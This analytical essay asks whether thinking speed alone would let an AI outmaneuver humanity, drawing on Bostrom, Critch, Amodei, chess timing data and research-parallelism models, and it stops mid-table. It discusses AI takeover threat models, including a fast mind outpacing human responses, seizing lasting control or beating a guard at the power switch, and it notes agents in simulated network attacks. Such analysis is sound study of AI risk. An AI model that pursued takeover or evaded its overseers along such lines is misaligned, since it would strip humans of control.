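# Whether thinking much faster would be enough for a mind to outmaneuver humanity

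## The argument from thinking speed

An artificial mind could surpass a human one by knowing more, reasoning better, existing in many copies at once, or thinking faster. Speed is the easiest of these to put a number on, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it would be enough to outmaneuver humanity. A mind thousands of times faster than a person would see people as nearly motionless, and could work out a plan, with an answer to every likely countermove, before anyone noticed that it had begun. Others reply that such a mind would still have to wait for experiments, machines and people, and that it would face billions of minds working in parallel. Nobody has built a mind of this kind, so both sides rely on arithmetic, thought experiments and comparison with present AI systems. Those systems combine speed with many copies and with abilities unlike a person's, so they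 are at best indirect evidence of what speed alone could do.

The argument usually comes as a picture, such as a falling teacup or a film in slow motion. As a list of premises it runs:

1. A mind with human abilities could run many times faster than a human brain.
2. It would then have years of thought between one human move and the next.
3. More thought gives better plans.
4. Better plans win.

If all of this holds, speed alone would let the mind outmaneuver humanity.

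Whether a mind could run that fast is an engineering question. If it could, multiplying its speed advantage by the time a human move takes gives the years of thinking it would have between moves. Most of the disagreement is about whether more thought gives better plans and whether better plans win, which are broad claims about how the world works. The list also omits a step, since a plan has to produce physical effects before it can win very much.

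### Counting time for a fast mind

Speed only means something by comparison. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, begins his study of fast computation from this point: if everything speeded up equally, nothing would change. The comparison that concerns the argument is with human thought. The speedup factor, written s, is how many times faster than a human a mind thinks. Subjective time is time as counted by the thinking that the mind gets done, as opposed to calendar time:

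subjective time = s × calendar time

At s = 1,000, one calendar year holds 1,000 years of thought.

The factor s multiplies serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes a chain of thoughts in which each step depends on the one before. Helpers cannot shorten such a chain by dividing up the steps. Sandberg contrasts adding up a long list of numbers, which many processors can split among themselves, with computing the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where each position depends on the last.

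For four values of s, the conversion from calendar time to subjective time is as follows.

| s | One second | One hour | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 years |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 4.2 days | 100 days | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 27 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,700 years | 1,000,000 years |

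These are years of unbroken thought. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year is at work for less than a quarter of it, so a mind that never rested would gain roughly another factor of four in working years. (A mind that closely resembled a human one might need its sleep.)

The same multiplication can test the premise that the mind would have years between human moves. An actor's decision cycle is the time it needs to notice a change, understand it, decide and act. For the mind to get one subjective year per cycle, s must equal the number of cycles in a calendar year. That number is 12 for a ministry that takes a month to respond, 365 for a firm that reconsiders its position every day, and about 3 million for a person who answers in ten seconds.

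So the premise can be true at modest speeds when the opponent is a slow institution, and false at very high speeds when the opponent is a guard with a hand on the power switch. If the guard needs half a second to act, a mind at s = 10,000 has about 83 minutes to think, which may be enough but is far less than years.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates three ways a mind could exceed human ones. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has a short wiki entry on each. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. *Quality superintelligence*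 (Pablo and Leo) describes a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human one and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, illustrates the three forms with a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. According to the guide, Bostrom holds that the forms differ in direct reach, the range of tasks that each does well as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind with enough time might find a way to multiply itself or make itself smarter. Anyone assessing speed alone therefore has to decide whether to include abilities that a fast mind could gain this way.

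Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right. At the lower speed, ten hours of reading take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon holds about four and a half years of thinking, enough for a thesis that needs no laboratory work. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day holds 913 years.

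The teacup example in the same passage is less accurate. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a cup in front of a mind at s = 10,000, which watches it fall "over the course of several hours" and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. A cup that falls 0.8 metres, roughly the height of a table, takes √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8), or about 0.4 seconds. Multiplied by 10,000, that is some 4,000 seconds, or 67 subjective minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres, or the mind would have to run at about s = 27,000. The error does little harm to Bostrom's point, since an hour is still a very long time to watch a cup fall, but it is a reason to check the arithmetic in such examples before drawing conclusions from them. Thinking faster would also let the mind order the replacement sooner without shortening the time it takes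 to deliver.

### People as plants

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has spent more than a decade explaining AI risk. He found that listeners who heard one story of how AI might go wrong would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion film instead, in which almost nobody at a railway station seems to move as a train pulls in. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions and acting 10 million times faster than people do, for 10 million subjective years, which is one calendar year. In this analogy, humans are to AI as plants are to humans, nearly stationary objects that a digital civilization could take apart for materials.

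Critch says he has tried the analogy on around 30 people, about half of whom also watched the film. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing the analogy, and those who watched the film seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. The trial was informal, since Critch judged the effect himself and had no comparison group that didn't hear the analogy. The results are some evidence about what gets people thinking, but they don't show whether the analogy is accurate.

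There is a reason to doubt that speed alone would be enough, because the analogy with plants gets some of its force from a difference in quality. Plants are slow, but they also have no brains, language or plans, so it is hard to say how much of the human advantage over them comes from speed. Even in extreme slow motion, a person, unlike a fern, could see a contest coming and prepare for it.

The film's slowdown is also far smaller than the factor of 10 million. Critch puts it at about 100, and one viewer calculated 26 by comparing a reported camera speed of 1,300 frames per second with playback at 50. This helps the argument in one respect, because people already look like statues at a fairly low s, but it means the film doesn't support the factor of 10 million.

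That factor comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor in an ordinary processor can switch about a billion times a second, and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 10 million. Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, gives the same ratio for the speed of the components and a lower one, about 2 million, for the speed of communication between them.

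Neither ratio estimates how fast a whole mind would think. One switch of a transistor does far less than one firing of a neuron, which combines signals from many other cells. If reproducing a single firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, the factor would drop from 10 million to 10,000. Nobody knows the right adjustment for a mind. A large network also spends much of its time moving data around the machine, and heat limits how hard chips can run. Some defenders of the analogy accept this but argue that a factor of 100 is plausible and would support the argument nearly as well. That is a fair reply, but the argument would then depend on a very different row of the table.

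### Amodei's ten to a hundred

The measured speeds of working AI systems are much lower than the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed would suggest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the AI systems of the day worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, because they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The chips running those systems already had transistors millions of times faster than neurons. As a forecast of a whole system's speed, the factor of 10 million would therefore have been 100,000 to a million times too high. Amodei also wrote that larger models tended to slow systems down and better chips tended to speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out up to that point.

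Pages per minute is only a rough measure of serial speed. A system that has to write out ten pages of working, at 20 seconds a page, needs more than three minutes to reach a conclusion that a person might reach in one. But human thought is slow enough to be easy to outpace. In a newsletter, Clark (2024) highlighted a California Institute of Technology paper on why people cannot think very quickly even though they process a lot of data.

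The speed figure is one part of Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", a term that *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) carried over from the earlier essay. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use everything that a person working at a computer can use, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs in millions of copies, which can work separately or together, and each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit this speed. He summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

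In the 2026 essay, Amodei turns that phrase into an exercise in which the reader is national security adviser to a major state in about 2027. A country of 50 million people appears, each of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. Amodei writes that "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten." In the same sentence he describes AI systems as operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", but he does not explain how hundreds became ten. He may have chosen ten to be cautious. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Fortune (2026), reporting on the essay the day after it came out, described the country as having the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

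Even if that judgement is right, it cannot settle the question about speed, because the country has all of Bostrom's forms at once. Its citizens are fast, numerous and brilliant. A single citizen of ordinary intelligence would get ten days of thinking for each of ours. Few people would give that person a good shot at taking over the world, though the answer is less obvious at s = 10,000.

### What "alone" and "outmaneuver" mean

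A mind has an advantage in speed alone when everything else about its starting position is ordinary. It has human-level quality, meaning it has the abilities of a capable person and takes the same kind of mental steps, but faster. There is only one copy of it. It has modest resources, such as an internet connection and about as much money as a household has saved, and it controls no army, factory or laboratory.

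The restriction applies only to what the mind starts with. Anything it later earns, learns or builds through its extra thinking counts as a product of speed, including copies of itself if it finds a way to make and run them. Otherwise the definition would decide the question in advance. A mind at s = 1,000 that switches between a thousand telephone calls also counts as one mind. The distinction between speed and quality blurs after a while, because someone who had studied for 500 subjective years would have expertise that no human has ever had, even if a human could think each individual thought.

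"Outmaneuver" can mean several outcomes, and writers don't always say when they shift from one to another. The weakest is winning a single contest, such as a trade, a negotiation or a break-in to a computer system. A stronger one is staying ahead of every response, so that the situation has already changed by the time people act. Sandberg describes the side that falls behind: an organization will probably fail to deal with a challenge that evolves faster than its leadership can notice, understand and react to it. The strongest is lasting control, where people couldn't dislodge the mind even with years to try. Amodei is referring to this kind of outcome when he writes of a country imposing its will on everyone else.

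Outpacing humans at a narrow task is weak evidence that speed would be enough to outmaneuver humanity. Automated traders react in milliseconds, faster than any human trader can, but people still write the exchange's rules and can halt trading.

### The objections in brief

Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. Returns to thinking time may diminish quickly, and a poor mind may stay poor at any speed, like the fast-thinking dog imagined by the writer Vernor Vinge. Humanity also has billions of minds working in parallel. Faster thinking does not speed up experiments, factories or deliveries, and some facts may be discoverable only by experiment. A mind in a computer can act on the physical world only through actuators, such as motors, robots or hired people, and Sandberg notes that large actuators respond slowly. Amodei points out that even an enormous increase in computing power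 extends forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly, because small errors grow so fast. Human institutions can also prepare in advance, hand their own defences to fast machines, or cut the power.

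## What extra thinking time buys

The premise that more thought gives better plans is easiest to test where the situation doesn't change during the thinking. Chess comes close, because the board stays the same while a player thinks, and the player can try out any move mentally before making it. Tournaments allow different amounts of time, so there are good records of how well people and programs play with more time and with less. These records make it possible to measure the returns to thinking time, meaning how much a decision or result improves when thinking time is multiplied.

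Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is Δ points stronger than another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. A bright beginner is rated about 1000, a good club player 1600, a master 2200 and a world champion 2800. The best chess programs, known as engines, are rated above 3500.

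### Doubling an engine's time

Giving a chess engine twice as much time is equivalent to running it on a computer twice as fast, because it can examine the same number of positions either way. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results of a 2016 test in which Andreas Strangmüller played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. He ran eight matches of 3,000 games each, doubling both sides' time from each match to the next. In the first match, the two sides had 10 and 20 seconds for the whole game, plus a fraction of a second per move. In the last, they had about 21 and 43 minutes, plus 13 and 26 seconds per move.

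| Thinking time (shortest = 1) | Gain in Elo | Total gain | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 144 | 144 | 49% |
| 2 to 4 | 133 | 277 | 54% |
| 4 to 8 | 112 | 389 | 58% |
| 8 to 16 | 101 | 490 | 63% |
| 16 to 32 | 93 | 583 | 65% |
| 32 to 64 | 73 | 656 | 70% |
| 64 to 128 | 59 | 715 | 73% |
| 128 to 256 | 51 | 766 | 77% |

Every doubling helped, but by less than the one before. Schüle's *Doubling of time control*, an online discussion of the experiment, reports a total gain of 766 points for 256 times the speed. In theory, a lead of that size gives an expected score of nearly 99%.

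The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because adding up the gains from a chain of matches can overstate the total. rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, includes a similar test of the engine Stockfish 9. Three doublings, starting from 15 seconds for 40 moves, gained 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in total. But when one side had eight times as long as the other in a direct match, the gap was 253. At the slowest pace in the test, a doubling gained 45 points, though that figure comes from only 100 games. Stockfish's *FAQ* explains that accurate measurements at this level take tens of thousands of games, and that Elo differences also depend on the pool of opponents.

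Ten doublings multiply thinking time by 1,024, about the same as a thousandfold speedup. Komodo's first doubling gained 144 points, but the gain fell by about 14% per doubling on average. If that decline continued, ten doublings from the shortest time would gain about 850 points. Without the decline, they would gain 1,440, enough to lift a good club player well above any world champion. Ten more doublings from the longest time would gain only about 250 points, for an expected score of 81%, and even an unlimited number would gain about 320. The benefit of a thousandfold speedup therefore depends on how much thinking the mind could do before. It would help far more with a decision due in seconds than with one that already allowed a month.

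Some of the shrinkage comes from the nature of chess. In the same discussion, Dann Corbit objected that the Elo figures hide improvement. He argued that an hour's thought gives a much better move than a second's, and that the rise in draws probably just shows more careful play by both sides. Schüle replied that the figures measure the difference between the two sides, and that only this difference shrinks. So a plan can keep getting better after it has stopped winning more often, if the opponent's plan is already good enough to avoid defeat.

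Extra thinking time might keep helping for longer in games where draws are less likely. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimated, without giving measurements, that today's top chess engines would gain almost nothing from doubled speed. He suggested that engines might gain more in Go, or in a version of chess without draws.

Returns to extra thinking time also depend on the thinker. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how quickly returns diminished varied with the position and with the quality of the program's evaluation function, the part that judges how good a position is. No single curve can therefore be carried over from chess engines to every mind, still less from chess to politics. Chess does leave plenty of room to outplay humans, since the best engines are rated some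 700 points above a world champion.

### Blitz, rapid and classical games

People play chess better with more time too. A standard classical game gives each player 150 minutes for 60 moves, a common form of rapid chess gives 25, and blitz gives 5. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, estimates that play is 240 Elo points weaker in rapid than in classical chess and 575 points weaker in blitz, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, rates the moves themselves by comparing them with the judgements of strong engines, so a lucky win doesn't raise a player's figure.

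These estimates also show diminishing returns. Going from blitz to rapid multiplies the time by five and gains 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from rapid to classical multiplies it by six and gains 240 points, or about 93 per doubling. If that last rate held, ten more doublings would add 930 points, enough for a good club player to play like a grandmaster. If the gain per doubling kept shrinking as it does across the three formats, ten more doublings would add something like 350 points. Three formats are weak evidence for either forecast, especially since after ten doublings a player would have more than 40 hours for each move.

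Some players lose much less than the average when they have to hurry. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan put the average loss at 200 to 210 rating points in the Melody Amber rapid tournaments and at 280 to 290 in the World Rapid championships, which allow ten minutes less. He measured no loss for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, in the rapid games that decided the title matches of 2016 and 2018. But the samples were small, and Carlsen's estimated rating for the 2018 games was 2945 plus or minus 190.

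Psychologists disagree about whether chess players play much worse when they play fast. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared rapid and classical games between the same leading grandmasters, who had less than 30 seconds a move in rapid games and about three minutes in classical ones. They used a program to count blunders, which in their main measure were moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best available. The grandmasters made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in classical games, which Chabris and Hearst considered a substantial difference. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that it was small, because the players had made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time.

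Gobet also pointed out that counting blunders misses small errors, which may decide more games at this level. Regan's method takes small errors into account, and he found a loss of 200 to 210 points in the same Monaco tournaments that supplied the study's rapid games. If only one of two equal players played that much worse, that player's expected score would drop from 50% to about 24%, which seems substantial.

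Gobet explains the modest rise in blunders by arguing that experts rely mostly on recognizing patterns, which is quick, and search ahead only along a few promising lines. As evidence, Gobet and Simon reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that Garry Kasparov's strength was only slightly lower when he played half a dozen or so strong opponents at once, with little time for each move. Fast games don't isolate recognition completely, because players still calculate in them, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) concluded. But if Gobet is broadly right, much of a grandmaster's strength comes from knowledge built up over years, and looking longer at one position adds little to that knowledge.

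Comparing quick and slow moves within the same games can give the false impression that thinking does harm. On moves that took them ten seconds or less, players rated 2000 to 2200 performed at 3235 by Regan's measure, far above any human champion. On moves that took ten to fifteen minutes, they performed at 1235, worse than an ordinary club player. Regan found the same pattern among eight-year-olds. This is probably because people move quickly when the right move is obvious and think for a long time when they are in trouble.

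A problem's difficulty can also matter more than the time available. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study in which time pressure had almost no effect on chess players' error rates unless they had less than ten seconds for a move.

### Language models that reason for longer

Language models can also take more time over an answer. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a longer chain of reasoning is roughly comparable to more subjective time. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. This tests the effect of more attempts rather than faster thinking, and results for AI agents often mix the two.

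When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing how the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the computation used to answer. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time that computation was multiplied by a given factor. Chess ratings rise similarly with computation before the gains start to shrink.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested reasoning length more directly in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics exam from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Further extensions added little, and too many could leave the model repeating itself in a loop.

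Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) tests models on tasks built to bring out this failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. In one task, a model has to count a couple of objects, but the question also contains irrelevant numerical details. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more these details distracted them. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better but tended to mistake a question for a familiar problem it resembled. The researchers varied the reasoning length themselves in part of the study, so answers got worse not only because harder questions take longer, which is probably the explanation for the decline in Regan's chess data.

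On long practical tasks, extra thinking can keep improving results for much longer. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on agents carrying out simulated attacks on computer networks. Progress through the attacks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. That is far less than a tenfold gain, but it is useful to an attacker who may need only one more step to succeed. Some of the gain also comes from outside the model's reasoning, because an agent with more tokens can try more actions and see how the network responds.

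In an earlier experiment, human experts gained more from extra time than AI agents did. In 2024 METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. When both sides had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The agents had this early lead because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

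Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the crossover at eight hours doesn't describe current systems. AISI's results suggest that agents now keep improving with budgets at which earlier ones would have stalled. Still, the agents of 2024 were faster than their human rivals and lost to them when both had more time. They also differed from people in many ways besides speed, so the comparison can't show what a human mind would do with the same speed advantage.

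### Whether speed can stand in for quality

The examples so far give extra time to a mind or program whose abilities stay much the same. Vinge's fast-thinking dog comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he doubted that speed could make up for a lack of ability and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The example is persuasive because nothing about how dogs think suggests that more time would lead them to algebra.

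One reply is that people have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't. Alan Turing based his 1936 model of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A person with enough paper, patience and time can in principle carry out any computation that a machine can, while a dog can't follow written instructions. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a more intelligent being would differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could match it given enough time.

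The reply is convincing about what is possible in principle, but the time required can be impractically long. Suppose one second of a smarter mind's thinking takes 10^15 simple operations, a common rough figure for the human brain, and a person works through one operation a second. Following that second of thought would take the person 32 million years, or 32 calendar years at s = 1,000,000. The person would also need the smarter mind's program, which universality doesn't provide, and could follow every step without understanding the result.

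A fast mind would use a computer instead of working by hand. If it managed to write a program more capable than itself, its speed would have led indirectly to higher-quality thinking. But it would first have to work out what to write, and being able to execute any program doesn't guarantee that it could.

Memory is a further difficulty. Turing's clerk can use as much paper as the job requires, and a mind in a computer could keep enormous files of notes. But it would still have to find and read the right note, and a mind like ours can consider only a few ideas at once, however fast it thinks. For work that divides into small steps, such as checking a long proof, consulting notes just takes extra time, which a fast mind has. An insight that depends on seeing how many facts fit together may be harder to reach one note at a time.

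It is harder to make up for missing concepts with extra time. Gobet recalls the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that Max Euwe, a former world chess champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes is 180 times as long, so a strong amateur whose mind ran at s = 180 would still have understood the position less well than Euwe after the same five seconds.

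The amateur could also use the speed to study chess rather than think longer about one position. At s = 1,000, 10,000 hours of study take ten calendar hours. A fast mind could gain expertise this way in subjects with good books and quick feedback. Where no one has worked out the concepts yet, it would have to invent them, and there is no reliable estimate of how long that takes.

Errors also accumulate over a long chain of thought. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and a chain of 10,000 steps has a chance of less than 1 in 20,000. A mind could use extra time to check its work. If it did every step three times and took the majority answer, and if its mistakes were independent of one another, the longer chain would have about a 97% chance of containing no mistake. But a mind that checks its own work is likely to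 repeat its misunderstandings, so this method is much better at catching slips in arithmetic than a false assumption that the mind never thinks to question.

Extra speed helps less with problems in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so each additional move by either player multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by about 35. A search running 1,000 times faster could therefore look only about two moves further ahead in the same time, one by each player. The same speedup would make up for only about two extra letters in a random lower-case password. Good judgement about which possibilities to ignore can save more time than extra speed can.

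Chess engines show that speed can make up for a good deal of quality under the right conditions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined at least 200 million positions per move. According to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 computer matches, Stockfish needs fewer than 100,000 positions per move to play at the level of a top human. Better software was therefore equivalent to at least a 2,000-fold increase in speed, or about eleven doublings. But Deep Blue still won, largely by searching an enormous number of positions that a grandmaster would never have considered.

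Gobet contrasts computers, which can make up for missing knowledge with intensive search, with people, who can't because there are too many possibilities and they can process too little information. A human mind at s = 1,000 would have a thousand times as long to search but the same small working memory. It would therefore be better at brute-force search than we are, but not nearly as good as a chess engine. Outside games, it would also lack exact rules for working out what each possible move would lead to.

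### A thousand years of the same mind

Most of these calculations assume that the mind keeps working well, which for a sped-up human includes staying sane and motivated. At s = 1,000, a calendar week lasts 19 subjective years, and an hour's wait for an email reply lasts almost six subjective weeks. Anyone alone for that long may become lonely, lose interest in the plan or develop fixed ideas that no one is there to challenge. No one has lived for a thousand years, so there is no human evidence of what that would do to a mind.

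An artificial mind needn't have these weaknesses. Its designers might make it incapable of boredom. It could pause while it waited for an answer, which would protect its sanity but give up some of its extra thinking time. If its reasoning went wrong, it could return to a saved earlier state, though it would forget what it had learned since. Nobody knows whether such a mind would stay on course for centuries. Machines can get stuck in repetitive loops even on a single exam question, as the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues showed.

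The mind would also need new input. Books could keep even a very fast reader busy for a long time and make it an expert in many subjects, but it couldn't learn from them what a particular official decided this morning or whether an untested compound is poisonous. It could spend a subjective year listing the possibilities and planning for each, but at s = 1,000 that year would take less than nine hours of calendar time, and the answer may not arrive until next week.

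## One fast mind compared with many slow ones

Humanity does a great deal of thinking each year because billions of people think at the same time. The obvious way to compare one fast mind with all of them is to count hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mind that never rests and runs 10,000 times faster than a human (s = 10,000) does the equivalent of 87.6 million hours of human thinking. A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, so the mind matches the hours of about 44,000 workers, roughly the staff of a large company.

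The world has far more researchers than that. Science|Business, a news site, reported a UNESCO count of 8.8 million in 2018. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, gives 1,486 full-time researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million in a population of 8.1 billion. A mind would need s of about 2.7 million to match their working hours, and about 5.4 billion to match the waking hours of everyone alive. The second figure is hundreds of times the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed.

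Many slow minds easily outdo one fast mind by this count, which assumes that an hour of one person's thinking is interchangeable with an hour of anyone else's. That assumption is badly wrong for many problems.

### Problems that more workers cannot shorten

Suppose someone has a million numbers to add, and each addition takes a person one second. A lone worker needs 11.6 days, and a mind at s = 10,000 needs 100 seconds. Sandberg describes how a crowd can finish sooner. Each helper adds one pair of numbers, then half of the helpers add pairs of the results, and so on until one number is left. Half a million people would need 20 rounds, or 20 seconds if passing on the results took no time.

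Now suppose the job is a million one-second steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The mind still takes 100 seconds, but the crowd takes 11.6 days because only one of its members can work at a time.

Most jobs fall between these extremes. The longest chain of dependent steps in a job is its critical path. If a job has T steps, C of them on the critical path, no crowd can finish in less time than one person needs for C steps. A mind working alone at s times human speed finishes in the time a person needs for T/s steps, so it beats any human crowd when s is greater than T/C. For a job of a million steps with a critical path of 1,000, T/C is 1,000, and a mind at s = 10,000 would finish in at most a tenth of the time any number of people would need.

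In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, some problems seem to be serial by nature. A standard example is working out the final output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones. If adding processors could drastically speed up this problem, it could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

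In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that took nearly 80 trillion squarings to solve. Each squaring was applied to the previous result, so using more computers wouldn't have helped. Rivest expected the puzzle to take about 35 years, even as computers improved. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. A team using specialized hardware that did each squaring faster needed only about two months.

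Outside mathematics, a critical path is rarely so rigid. Sandberg warns that people can often restate a problem, settle for an approximation or find a shortcut that works in the cases they care about. For example, programs routinely solve large logic problems from circuit design, although computer scientists expect the general form to have no efficient solution. Nobody knows T/C for designing a drug or winning an election, and reorganizing the work could change it.

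Large groups also lose time in ways that a single mind doesn't. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose five programmers have five weeks of work left when five more join them. The newcomers get nothing useful done for four weeks, and teaching them takes half of the original team's time. By then the team has done 10 of the 25 person-weeks of work, and all ten programmers need another week and a half for the rest, so they finish half a week later than the original five would have alone. If ten weeks of work had been left, the same newcomers would have helped the team finish two weeks sooner, so the law applies mainly to help that arrives near the end.

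Communication takes time too. A group of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. Managers can cut most of these conversations by dividing the work well, but a mind working alone needs none of them.

### The duplication exponent

Economists who study research often describe the losses from working in parallel with a single number, the duplication exponent λ, where N people make progress N^λ times as fast as one person. Doubling the number of people doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, partly because some of them repeat others' work.

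If a mind of ordinary ability makes progress in proportion to its speed, it keeps up with N people when s = N^λ. For 12 million researchers, that gives:

| λ | s needed, same working hours | s needed if the mind never rests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 680 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 790 |
| 0.75 | 204,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 | 12 million | 2.7 million |

With the 2018 count of researchers, the first column would be about 3,000 for λ = 0.5 and 160,000 for λ = 0.75. Updating the count therefore makes little difference, but the choice of λ can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

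The comparison makes several generous assumptions. It treats all 12 million researchers as working on one problem, though they are spread across every field of science and engineering. It assumes that the fast mind has the abilities of an average researcher and that its progress rises in proportion to s, which ignores time spent waiting for experiments. It also applies the same exponent to workforces of every size, from one person to millions, although a second researcher probably adds a larger share than the twelve-millionth does.

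Estimates of λ are poor, and there is a mathematical reason why. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth in which technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × N^λ × A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn / (1 − φ). Historical data on researchers and technology can therefore reveal λ / (1 − φ), but not λ itself. For example, severe duplication (λ = 0.5, φ = 0) produces the same long-run growth as no duplication with ideas getting harder to find (λ = 1, φ = −1). *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. This comparison helps predict whether AI progress would accelerate,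 but it doesn't show how many slow researchers one fast one is worth.

Studies of individual firms offer more direct evidence. In 1993 the economist Samuel Kortum reported estimates of between 0.1 and 0.6 for the exponent that relates a firm's patents to its research spending. These aren't quite estimates of λ, because a patent isn't a fixed amount of progress and a firm that spends more may be paying higher salaries instead of hiring more people. But they suggest that the hours comparison, which assumes λ = 1, is too favourable to the crowd. If λ is between 0.4 and 0.75, a mind would have to think between several hundred and about 200,000 times as fast as a human to match the world's researchers, and that range is too wide to settle much.

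### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to ask how much worse research would go if researchers were slower. They imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
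| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

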